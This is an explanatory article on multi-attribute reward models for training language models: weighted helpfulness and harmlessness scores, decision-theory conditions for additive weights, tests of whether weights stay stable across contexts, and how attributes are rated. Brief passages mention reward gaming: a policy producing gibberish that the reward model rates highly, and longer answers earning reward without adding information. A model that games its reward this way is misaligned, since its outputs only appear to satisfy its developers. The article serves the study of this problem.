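# Multi-attribute reward models and the stability of attribute weights across contexts

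## What is a multi-attribute reward model?

A multi-attribute reward model scores an AI system's response to a prompt on several named qualities, called attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results into one number, the reward. Developers use the reward to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. When attributes conflict, as when the most helpful answer is also a risky one, which answer earns the higher reward depends on the weights.

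### Learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text. After this stage it can continue any passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had gone through only this first stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a list of dates. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training gave the name and the president's years in office, then stopped.

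Much of that later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Before the method was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on simulated robots and Atari games, for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the robot to maximise that function. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach new behaviours like the backflip. In some tasks people found it easier to compare two clips than to give one an absolute score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning their preferences.

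Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

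Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy. The reward also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Dorka (2024) notes in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* that without this penalty, the policy can end up producing gibberish that the reward model rates highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

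### From preference pairs to a single score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a rater preferred; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 of them. To get from such labels to scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

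P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one beats the other. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

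The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It learns from pairs of responses, without target scores, by reducing the loss −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores the preferred response one point below, the loss is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference probability unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another response's reward.

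According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the number reflects whatever aspects of a response the raters used to judge the training examples. If they liked both accuracy and length, both affect the score, in proportions that nobody chose and nobody can work out from the score afterwards. When training InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first even if a user's request was potentially harmful. In their final evaluations, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what they really cared about. The reward model learned the training trade-off from the raters' judgements and had no setting for changing it later. Those judgements also varied between raters, with any two of the training contractors agreeing on about 73% of comparisons.

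Using a single score also requires a strong assumption, that one quantity determines every preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that often fail in practice. The standard example is helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models that learn one score from a dataset with examples of both.

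### Several scores and a weighted sum

A multi-attribute reward model keeps the aims apart until the last step:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y).

Here rᵢ(x, y) is the attribute score of response y on attribute i, wᵢ is the attribute weight, and R is the reward that goes to the policy. Dorka distinguishes weights that developers fix in advance from weights that a small network learns from preference pairs. Many experiments use only two attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness, but *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model with 19. The policy still receives one number per response, so the reinforcement-learning step can stay the same.

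One reason to score attributes separately is to diagnose problems in the reward model. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward model that gives a response a high score, 40% of it for helpfulness and 60% for length. A developer who can see this breakdown, and not just the total, can tell that the model rewards long answers and exclude length from the score.

The example is realistic, because length matters a great deal in human ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after controlling for the model that wrote the response and eleven other features of the text. Part of this may be deserved, since longer answers can hold more information, and participants tended to perceive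 them as more factual. But a policy can learn to write longer answers without adding information. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a reward for length alone recovers most of what RLHF adds to a model trained only to imitate example answers.

Splitting the score into attributes does not by itself remove the preference for longer responses. Wang and colleagues found that most of their other attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the total score would still have favored length even with a weight of zero on verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the result had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. On a different set of prompts and responses, the same subtraction could correct too much or too little.

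Weights also let developers set priorities deliberately. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on w₁ times a helpfulness objective plus (1 − w₁) times a harmlessness objective, and varied w₁ to see how well the model could trade one against the other. Changing priorities then requires a new value of w₁ and a new training run, whereas with a single-score model it would require new labels from the raters.

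Some evidence suggests that separate scores also provide a better training signal. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, compares reward models with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness to one with a single output. The best multi-output design gave the trained model the highest win rates on both attributes, a second gave marginal gains, and the single-output design left the model performing far worse than before training. This is one comparison on one base model, and such a severe collapse suggests that the single-output reward model failed to learn at all. InstructGPT showed that training with a single score can work.

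### An example with two answers

Suppose a user asks a question and a language model gives two answers. Answer A is thorough but riskier, and it scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. Answer B is less detailed but safer, and it scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
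| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.60, even though the answers and their attribute scores are the same. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, A's reward is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.8 − 0.2w. The two are equal at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Training pushes the policy towards answers like A when w is above that value and towards answers like B when it is below.

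The arithmetic assumes that the two scores are on comparable scales. In any weighted sum with positive weights, a gain on one attribute can offset a loss on another. A third answer with 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness would score 0.70 under the first pair of weights and beat answer B. Some developers reject this trade-off. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that also scores helpfulness and safety separately, but combines the scores so that truly unsafe content receives zero reward however helpful it is.

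A question about how much of a medicine is safe to take may need different weights from a maths problem. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid. They think safety should count heavily on prompts that could easily draw out an unsafe response, and much less on maths, where helpfulness should be the main concern. ArmoRM therefore sets its weights separately for each prompt.

Fixed weights are less of a problem than they seem, though. Two answers to a maths problem will usually be about equally harmless. If both score 0.95 for harmlessness, that term adds the same amount to each, and the more helpful answer gets the higher total score at any positive weight on helpfulness. Fixed weights cause problems when the right trade-off between the attributes differs between questions, or when a harmlessness score changes for reasons unrelated to harm.

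It is a separate, empirical question whether the same weights apply across contexts, both in the systems people build and in the judgements those systems learn from.

### Four places to look for a weighting

The people who give feedback have a weighting, which researchers estimate from their choices. Chen and colleagues found that each standard deviation of length raised scores by 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics. The reward model's weighting is in its formula or, if it outputs only a single score, in how that score changes when one quality of a response changes. In training, the weighting is how strongly each attribute actually influences the policy. The finished language model's weighting is in how it resolves conflicts between qualities when it answers users, which it does without a reward model.

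Attribute weights can be stable in one of these places but not in another. A developer can write 0.7 and 0.3 into a formula and apply them to every prompt, even if the raters behind the attribute scores would trade helpfulness against harmlessness differently for medicines than for maths. A fixed weight can also have little effect. In one experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, a toxicity classifier supplied the harmlessness score, and the policy already scored 0.999 out of 1 before training. The score had almost no room to rise, so the weight on it could do little to improve the policy. After training, the model retains only the behaviour it learned on the training prompts, not the formula itself.

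## What does an attribute weight mean, and when can it be called stable?

Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several respects, used weighted sums long before reward models existed. Their theory specifies when a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences and what the weights then measure. Both matter for stability, because two weights are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

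### When preferences fit a weighted sum

The general form is the additive value function. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, define it for two options x and y that vary on n attributes. A person finds x at least as good as y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

Each function vᵢ turns the level of attribute i into a value. A reward model's weighted sum is the special case in which vᵢ is the attribute's weight times its score.

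Such functions exist only if the preferences satisfy an independence condition. When two options have the same level of some attributes, that shared level must not affect which option the person prefers. For example, if two answers are equally safe, the person must prefer the same one whether both are very safe or both are risky. Keeney and Raiffa called this condition mutual preferential independence in their 1976 work on decision analysis.

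With three or more attributes that matter to the person, independence is enough if the person can compare any two options, the comparisons are consistent with each other, and the attributes vary finely enough to allow exact matches. With only two attributes, as in many experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Suppose (2, 1) stands for a response at level 2 on helpfulness and level 1 on harmlessness. If a rater is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also between (2, 0) and (0, 2), the rater must be indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2). This is because the first two judgements imply that each step up in helpfulness is worth as much as the same step up in harmlessness, so it cannot matter which attribute is at level 2 and which is at level 1.

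Helpfulness and harmlessness can fail the more basic condition, independence. Suppose a user asks how to break into a stranger's email account. One response is a vague outline with a helpfulness score of 0.2, and the other is a complete working guide with a score of 0.9. Both score 0.1 for harmlessness. Most raters would prefer the outline. Then suppose the user has lost the password to their own account, and two responses with the same helpfulness scores both score 1 for harmlessness. Most raters would prefer the complete guide. The first preference requires v(0.9) to be less than v(0.2) for helpfulness, and the second requires it to be greater. No value functions satisfy both, so no weights do either. The preference reverses because more help with a harmful request adds to the harm, so there is no benefit to weigh against it.

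A developer could reply that the complete guide should have received a lower harmlessness score than the outline. If the scorer caught every such difference, a weighted sum might rank the two responses correctly. But a scorer that only labels both responses unsafe will miss the difference between them.

Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a meal with two attributes, main course and wine. Gourmets who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish violate independence, but many decision analysts would instead blame the choice of attributes. By the same reasoning, developers could redefine helpfulness as help towards legitimate aims, so that a guide to breaking into an account scores low. Whoever scores helpfulness must then also judge harm, and the weight on harmlessness no longer reflects harm's full effect on the overall score.

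Developers can also keep the attributes but replace the plain sum with a conditional reward, as OpenAI did when it gave truly unsafe content zero reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional reward to train models that critique two responses and then say which is better. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if the critique matches the main points of a human critique. The weight on critique quality is therefore λ when the verdict is correct and zero when it is wrong. The researchers wanted to reward sound critiques because they had found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed ones. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so there was little to reward.

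Even when independence holds, there may be some losses that no gain on another attribute can offset. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that can invest in software or in the cocaine market, and that cares about profit and its public image. There may be no profit large enough to make the cocaine project as attractive as the software project. A weighted sum can express this for large losses if the scores have upper limits. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness. A fall of 0.5 in harmlessness lowers the total by 1.5 points, and a gain in helpfulness can add at most 1. A fall of 0.1 lowers the total by only 0.3 points, which a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset.

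### Why a weight needs a scale

Independence guarantees that suitable value functions exist, but not that a developer's attribute scores are those functions. In a discussion in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), decision analyst Smith asks fellow analyst Dyer whether Keeney and Raiffa's condition is enough to ensure additivity. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds a qualification for cases where analysts define each attribute's value function independently. Reward-model developers usually do this, obtaining the attribute scores first and adding them afterwards.

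In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant choosing an office cares about commuting time and the percentage of clients who live nearby. To accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20, the consultant wants the percentage to rise from 70 to 78, or from 78 to 88 if it starts at 78. A fixed weight on the raw percentage cannot represent these preferences, because the same five extra minutes require a gain of eight points in one case and ten in the other. An additive value function still can, if the step from 70 to 78 is worth as much as the step from 78 to 88.

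Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another. In a weighted sum where each score is proportional to value, the ratio of the two weights determines this trade-off. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a gain of about 0.04 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the same loss requires a gain of 0.15.

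The size of a single weight has no meaning on its own because it depends on the attribute's scale. If a developer changes the harmlessness scale from 0–1 to 0–100 and divides its weight by 100, every response keeps the same reward. For this reason, Bouyssou and Pirlot argue that it makes no sense to set weights by asking whether one attribute is "more important" than another. People can answer only if the question specifies amounts, such as whether a rise in helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.9 is worth more than a rise in harmlessness from 0.9 to 1.

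### How people respond to ranges and questions

Analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst available option to 10 for the best. On such a scale, a weight represents the whole distance between worst and best, so it has to grow when that distance grows. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjust their weights by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for the weight ratios directly.

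In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared three ways of asking people for attribute weights. According to Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), participants considered jobs with starting salaries of $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. When people rated importance directly, doubling the vacation range did not raise the weight on vacation. If someone rates vacation half as important as salary in both cases, the whole vacation range is worth $5,000, so a day is worth $500 with the narrow range and $250 with the wide one. People came closer to the adjustment needed to keep a day's value constant when they compared one whole range with the other (swing weighting), or when they changed a salary until the salary difference mattered as much as the vacation difference.

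*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects such results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results average 0.34. Fischer's are 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

Poor adjustment can change a decision. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. After the analyst stretches every attribute to run from 0 to 10, the $200 difference between the cheapest and most expensive cars spans the whole price scale. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, although it beats the other two only on price. A full correction for the narrow price range cuts the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins easily. With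 an adjustment of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the weight on price is 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 points to 4.9.

Monat thinks people have a wider range in mind than the available options cover, and he does not conclude that their sense of importance is wrong. He proposes scales whose ends reflect the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine, so that importance weights need no adjustment. A fixed scoring guide for AI responses resembles such a scale, as long as the scorer applies it the same way to every set of responses. By contrast, dividing each attribute score by its standard deviation within a batch makes the scale depend on the batch.

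The kind of question also affects the weights. In a choice task, people pick one of two options. In a matching task, they fill in a missing number, such as a price, to make two options equally good. Suppose someone says that a better laptop would match a cheaper one if it cost $900. To be consistent, that person should choose the cheaper laptop when the better one costs $1,000. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published 1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, describe a systematic departure from this consistency, in which people are more likely to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because the most important attribute gets more weight when the aim is to tell options apart than when the aim is to make them equal.

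Building reward models involves both choice and matching. Raters choose when they label preference pairs, and a developer matches when working out how much helpfulness should make up for a given loss of harmlessness. Rating is a third kind of task, and *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that rating-scale judgements fell between choices and matching. One person could therefore supply three different sets of weights for the same responses on the same topic.

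Researchers dispute whether the weights change between tasks. In three experiments by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), people rated the attractiveness of simple gambles or stated a price they would pay for them. The order of preference changed with the type of judgement, but the data did not fit the theory of Tversky and his colleagues. Mellers and her co-authors attributed the results to a change in how people combine the information. If they are right, that change will appear as a shift in weights in a model that assumes a weighted sum for both tasks.

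### Five reasons why a weight can appear to shift

Suppose an analyst estimates attribute weights from ratings of answers to maths questions, then does the same for medical questions and gets different weights. The trade-off between attributes may have changed, but four other causes can produce the same difference.

An estimated weight can change because the scale of the scores changes. Suppose an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score responses, uses the full range from 0 to 1 for the harmlessness of maths answers but compresses the same differences into half that range for medical answers. A true weight of 2 on harmlessness will then be estimated as 4 for medical answers. Human scores can shift too. Baron points out that a raw exam score means something different if the teacher grades on a curve, and that people treat unfamiliar numbers similarly, judging them against the others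 they have seen. When Mellers and her co-authors changed the mix of gambles that people saw, the numbers people gave changed, but their order of preference hardly did.

Another cause is a difference in spread. An attribute's effective weight is its weight times the spread of its scores among the responses compared, usually measured by the standard deviation. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a true weight of 2 in both contexts. Among the maths answers, helpfulness has a spread of 1 and harmlessness 0.1, while among the medical answers the spreads are 0.5 and 1.

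| | Maths questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Spreads | 1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Effective weights | 2 and 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Exchange rate | 1 | 1 |

Helpfulness has ten times the influence of harmlessness on the maths answers and half its influence on the medical answers. If the two scores vary independently, helpfulness accounts for 99% of the variance in reward for the maths answers and 20% for the medical answers. Yet in both sets, one unit of harmlessness makes up for one unit of helpfulness. An analyst who divides each score by its standard deviation before estimating the weights will report the effective weights, and may wrongly conclude that priorities have reversed.

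Correlations cause the same confusion. Baron criticises a study of car preferences for reporting correlations instead of rates of substitution, which made it hard to tell how much changes in variance had contributed to the results. Effective weights still matter for training because they determine which attribute separates high-reward responses from low-reward ones. Normalising the summed reward doesn't change their ratio, because it divides both terms by the same number.

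A change in the scale of the scores affects the estimated weight, while a change in how much the responses differ affects the effective weight. If the judge compresses the harmlessness scores to half their range, the estimated weight doubles and the effective weight stays the same. If the responses really are more alike in harmlessness, the estimated weight stays the same and the effective weight falls.

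The analyst may also have left out an attribute that is correlated with one in the model. Let the true value of a response be h + 0.5c, where h is helpfulness and c is correctness, and suppose the analyst measures only h. On maths questions, the more helpful answers also tend to be more correct, and c rises by 0.8 for each unit of h. A linear regression of value on h alone credits helpfulness with the effect of both attributes and gives it a weight of

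1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4.

On questions about obscure medical conditions, the more helpful answers contain more detail and more mistakes. If c falls by 0.2 for each unit of h, the regression gives

1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9.

The estimated weight on helpfulness has dropped by more than a third, although the true weights are 1 and 0.5 in both contexts. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression, the bias is zero if the missing attribute has no effect on value or is uncorrelated with the measured one. In the logistic models that developers fit to preference pairs, a missing attribute can shrink the weights on the measured attributes even when it is uncorrelated with those attributes.

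Leaving out an interaction has a similar effect. Suppose helpfulness counts only to the extent that a response is harmless, and the true value is s + 2hs, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. The weight on helpfulness is then 2s. Suppose also that harmlessness varies independently of helpfulness and averages 0.9 among the maths answers and 0.3 among the medical answers. A model without the product term gives helpfulness a weight of 1.8 for maths and 0.6 for medicine, even though the same rule produced both sets of judgements. A curved value function, like the consultant's preference for nearby clients, can also produce different weights when the responses in two contexts lie on different parts of the curve.

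The remaining cause is a real change of exchange rate, in which people give a different answer about the same amounts of the same attributes. Baron found such a change in a study of 53 people, most of them students. He described a $90 CD player in a shop an hour and a half away and asked how much they would pay for one only half an hour away. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16. When he asked about a $270 television and the same two journeys, an hour was worth about $29. Dollars and hours are the same units in both questions, so neither a new scale nor a different spread explains the difference. Baron thinks people judge a saving as a proportion of the price, when they should consider what else they could do with the money.

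Reversing the question changed the answer more. When Baron asked how far people would travel to save $20 on a $110 CD player, their answers implied that an hour was worth about $40. A comparison between two contexts therefore has to use the same kind of question in both.

### A test of stability

A test of stable weights has to rule out the other explanations. The attributes must be measured the same way in both contexts, with the same scorer, instructions and scale, and no rescaling to fit each set of responses. The analyst can check this by including responses that suit both contexts and have known attributes, such as a polite refusal or an answer with a planted error. If the scorer gives the same response different scores in the two contexts, the scale differs between them.

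Each attribute must also vary enough across the responses, and it should cover a similar range in both contexts. If harmlessness hardly varies among the maths answers, no method can estimate its weight there precisely. The qualities of a language model's answers tend to be correlated by default, so researchers should write or edit some answers to break the pattern, such as ones that are helpful but risky, safe but useless, or long but empty. Editing one quality at a time also keeps the others from changing with it, which reduces the bias from unmeasured attributes.

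The analyst then fits one model to both contexts, with a term that lets each weight differ between them. Let Δh and Δs be the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness between the two responses in a pair, and let z be 0 for maths and 1 for medicine. The difference in value is

ΔV = aΔh + bΔs + z(pΔh + qΔs).

The terms with p and q are the attribute-by-context interactions, which measure how much each weight changes from maths to medicine. The exchange rate, in units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness, is b/a for maths and (b + q)/(a + p) for medicine. The weights are stable if these ratios are equal. If helpfulness and harmlessness interact within a context, the model needs a term for that too, and the analyst should compare exchange rates at the same levels of both attributes.

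Weights can be stable even when p and q are not zero. Suppose a and b are both 2. If p and q are both −1, both weights fall to 1, and the exchange rate is still 1. This can happen in a logistic model when raters are less consistent about medicine, because noisier choices shrink all the weights by the same factor. If p is 0 and q is −1, the weights become 2 and 1, and the exchange rate halves.

The two ratios would probably differ somewhat even if the context stayed the same. To measure this variation, researchers can reword each prompt several times without changing its meaning and estimate the exchange rate again for each set of paraphrases. The variation among these estimates is the noise floor. If the paraphrases give exchange rates between 0.9 and 1.1, a change from 1.0 to 1.05 between maths and medicine could easily be noise, but a change to 1.8 could not. If they give rates between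 0.5 and 2, the change to 1.8 is not evidence that topic affects the exchange rate. In that case, either the weights are unstable under rewording or the sample is too small to estimate them.

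## How are the separate attributes scored?

Developers usually score attributes with a separate reward model for each one, a single network with several outputs, or an LLM judge that applies one criterion at a time. A weighted sum of these scores balances helpfulness against harmlessness only if the scores measure those attributes.

### A separate model for each attribute

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with one set of human preference pairs for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A developer can train a separate reward model on each set with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and use the two outputs as attribute scores. In October 2026, HH-RLHF had over 28,000 monthly downloads, and developers had used it to train more than 500 public reward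 models.

Training one model cannot affect the other because they share no parameters, but their scores are hard to compare. Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably raters prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. Suppose raters nearly always agree on which of two answers is more harmful but often split over which is more helpful. A slight difference in harm can then produce a larger gap in scores than a big difference in helpfulness, so the trade-off between the two scores depends partly on how consistent the raters were.

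### One network with several outputs

Ratings avoid this problem by asking people how much of each attribute a response has. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, following guidelines that described every rating level. The final dataset has 37,120 samples.

A reward model trained on such data is a language model with a final linear layer that has one output per attribute. Dorka gives the usual loss for M attributes as

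L(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σᵢ ( f_θ(x, y)ᵢ − lᵢ )², with i running from 1 to M.

Here f_θ(x, y)ᵢ is the network's output for attribute i, and lᵢ is the rating that people gave. If they rated a response 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the network outputs 3.5 and 1.2, these two attributes add 0.25 and 0.04 to the loss. The network learns from single responses, so training doesn't require pairs of responses.

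Dorka argues that ratings also preserve information that preference labels lose. A preference label doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, so the Bradley–Terry loss can penalise a good response that narrowly lost in the same way as a terrible one. Ratings also have a fixed scale, so a 3 should mean the same on every prompt if raters apply the guidelines consistently.

Training with squared error pushes each predicted score towards the average rating. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the best prediction is 2, although no rater chose it. Dorka's model therefore predicts several quantiles of each attribute's ratings, which can show that raters are split. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute.

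HelpSteer had one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five attributes but had at least three annotators per response, who rated two responses to each prompt one after the other. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the first round, kappa was only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators, kept the three closest ratings of each response and dropped responses on which annotators still disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Kappa rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreements raises agreement, and the team discarded about half of all annotations.

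The final HelpSteer2 dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs that checks whether a model gives the better response the higher score. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer. The prompts and responses also changed between the datasets, so better ratings may explain only part of the gain.

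### LLM judges

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge instead. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a description of a criterion, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The judge needs no further training. Developers can add up its scores or use them as ratings to train a regression model. UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 240,000 responses with attribute scores from a GPT model, can be used to train such a regression model.

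A judge can assess each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests for its main experiments because earlier work found halo effects in both human raters and LLM judges. In a halo effect, a good overall impression or a high score on one quality raises the scores for other qualities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides for language models, reports that a guide with few criteria encourages judges to ignore whatever it leaves out, but that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

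Scoring attributes in separate requests does not make the verdicts reliable. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two LLM judges on 931 criteria, applied to answers from three AI research tools. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. The judges agreed most about the weakest tool, whose failures both could see, and least about the strongest, where kappa was 0.31 on the most important criteria. If the same holds during training, attribute scores will get noisier as the policy improves.

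### Do the scores measure what their names say?

The two HelpSteer datasets show how strongly people's ratings of different attributes correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
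| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer2, ratings for helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated. This may be because wrong answers rarely help anyone, or because of a halo effect, in which annotators who like an answer rate it highly on both. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

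*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate the halo effect from real correlations between traits in student essays, which raters score on several traits of writing. Across twelve LLM judges, the raw correlations between trait scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Most of this was real, because good writers tend to be good at several things. The study used a statistical model to remove the correlation that the essays' actual quality could explain, and measured what remained. On one set of essays, the median remaining correlation was 0.19 for the LLM judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the judges, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. The LLM judges therefore showed a halo effect, but usually a smaller one than the humans did. It is unclear whether this holds for chatbot answers.

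A halo effect would also break a simplifying assumption in Lou and colleagues' training method, that the ratings of a given response on different attributes vary independently around their means. A rater who happens to like a response would rate it higher on every attribute. The 0.94 correlation does not itself refute the assumption, because helpfulness and correctness can rise together from one response to the next while raters' errors stay unrelated.

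Ratings were less strongly correlated with length in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that annotators were less swayed by verbosity, and suggest that a model trained on separate verbosity ratings can learn to distinguish long answers from good ones. Better instructions may have helped, but the newer responses also came from stronger and more varied models and were three times as long on average, and the strength of a correlation depends on which responses people compare. For example, coherence was also less strongly correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, where its average rating was 3.64 out of 4. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to nearly all the responses being coherent, so annotators may still care about coherence as much as before.

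The narrow range also lowers the effective weight of coherence. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, against 1.27 for helpfulness. If the reward model's scores have similar spreads to the ratings, coherence has about half as much influence as helpfulness when the two are weighted equally.

### Looking for attributes inside reward models

Researchers can also check whether a trained reward model distinguishes the attributes. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model, took the vector it computes just before its final score, and trained a small classifier to predict an attribute label from that vector. The labels cover harmlessness, from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the five HelpSteer attributes. The easy version of the test has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless,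 and the hard version has three.

None of the reward models ranked high on every attribute. On the easy version, accuracy for harmlessness ranged from 54.5%, barely above chance, to 90.9%. The researchers suggest that the training data may emphasise some attributes over others, or that current training methods do not balance them well.

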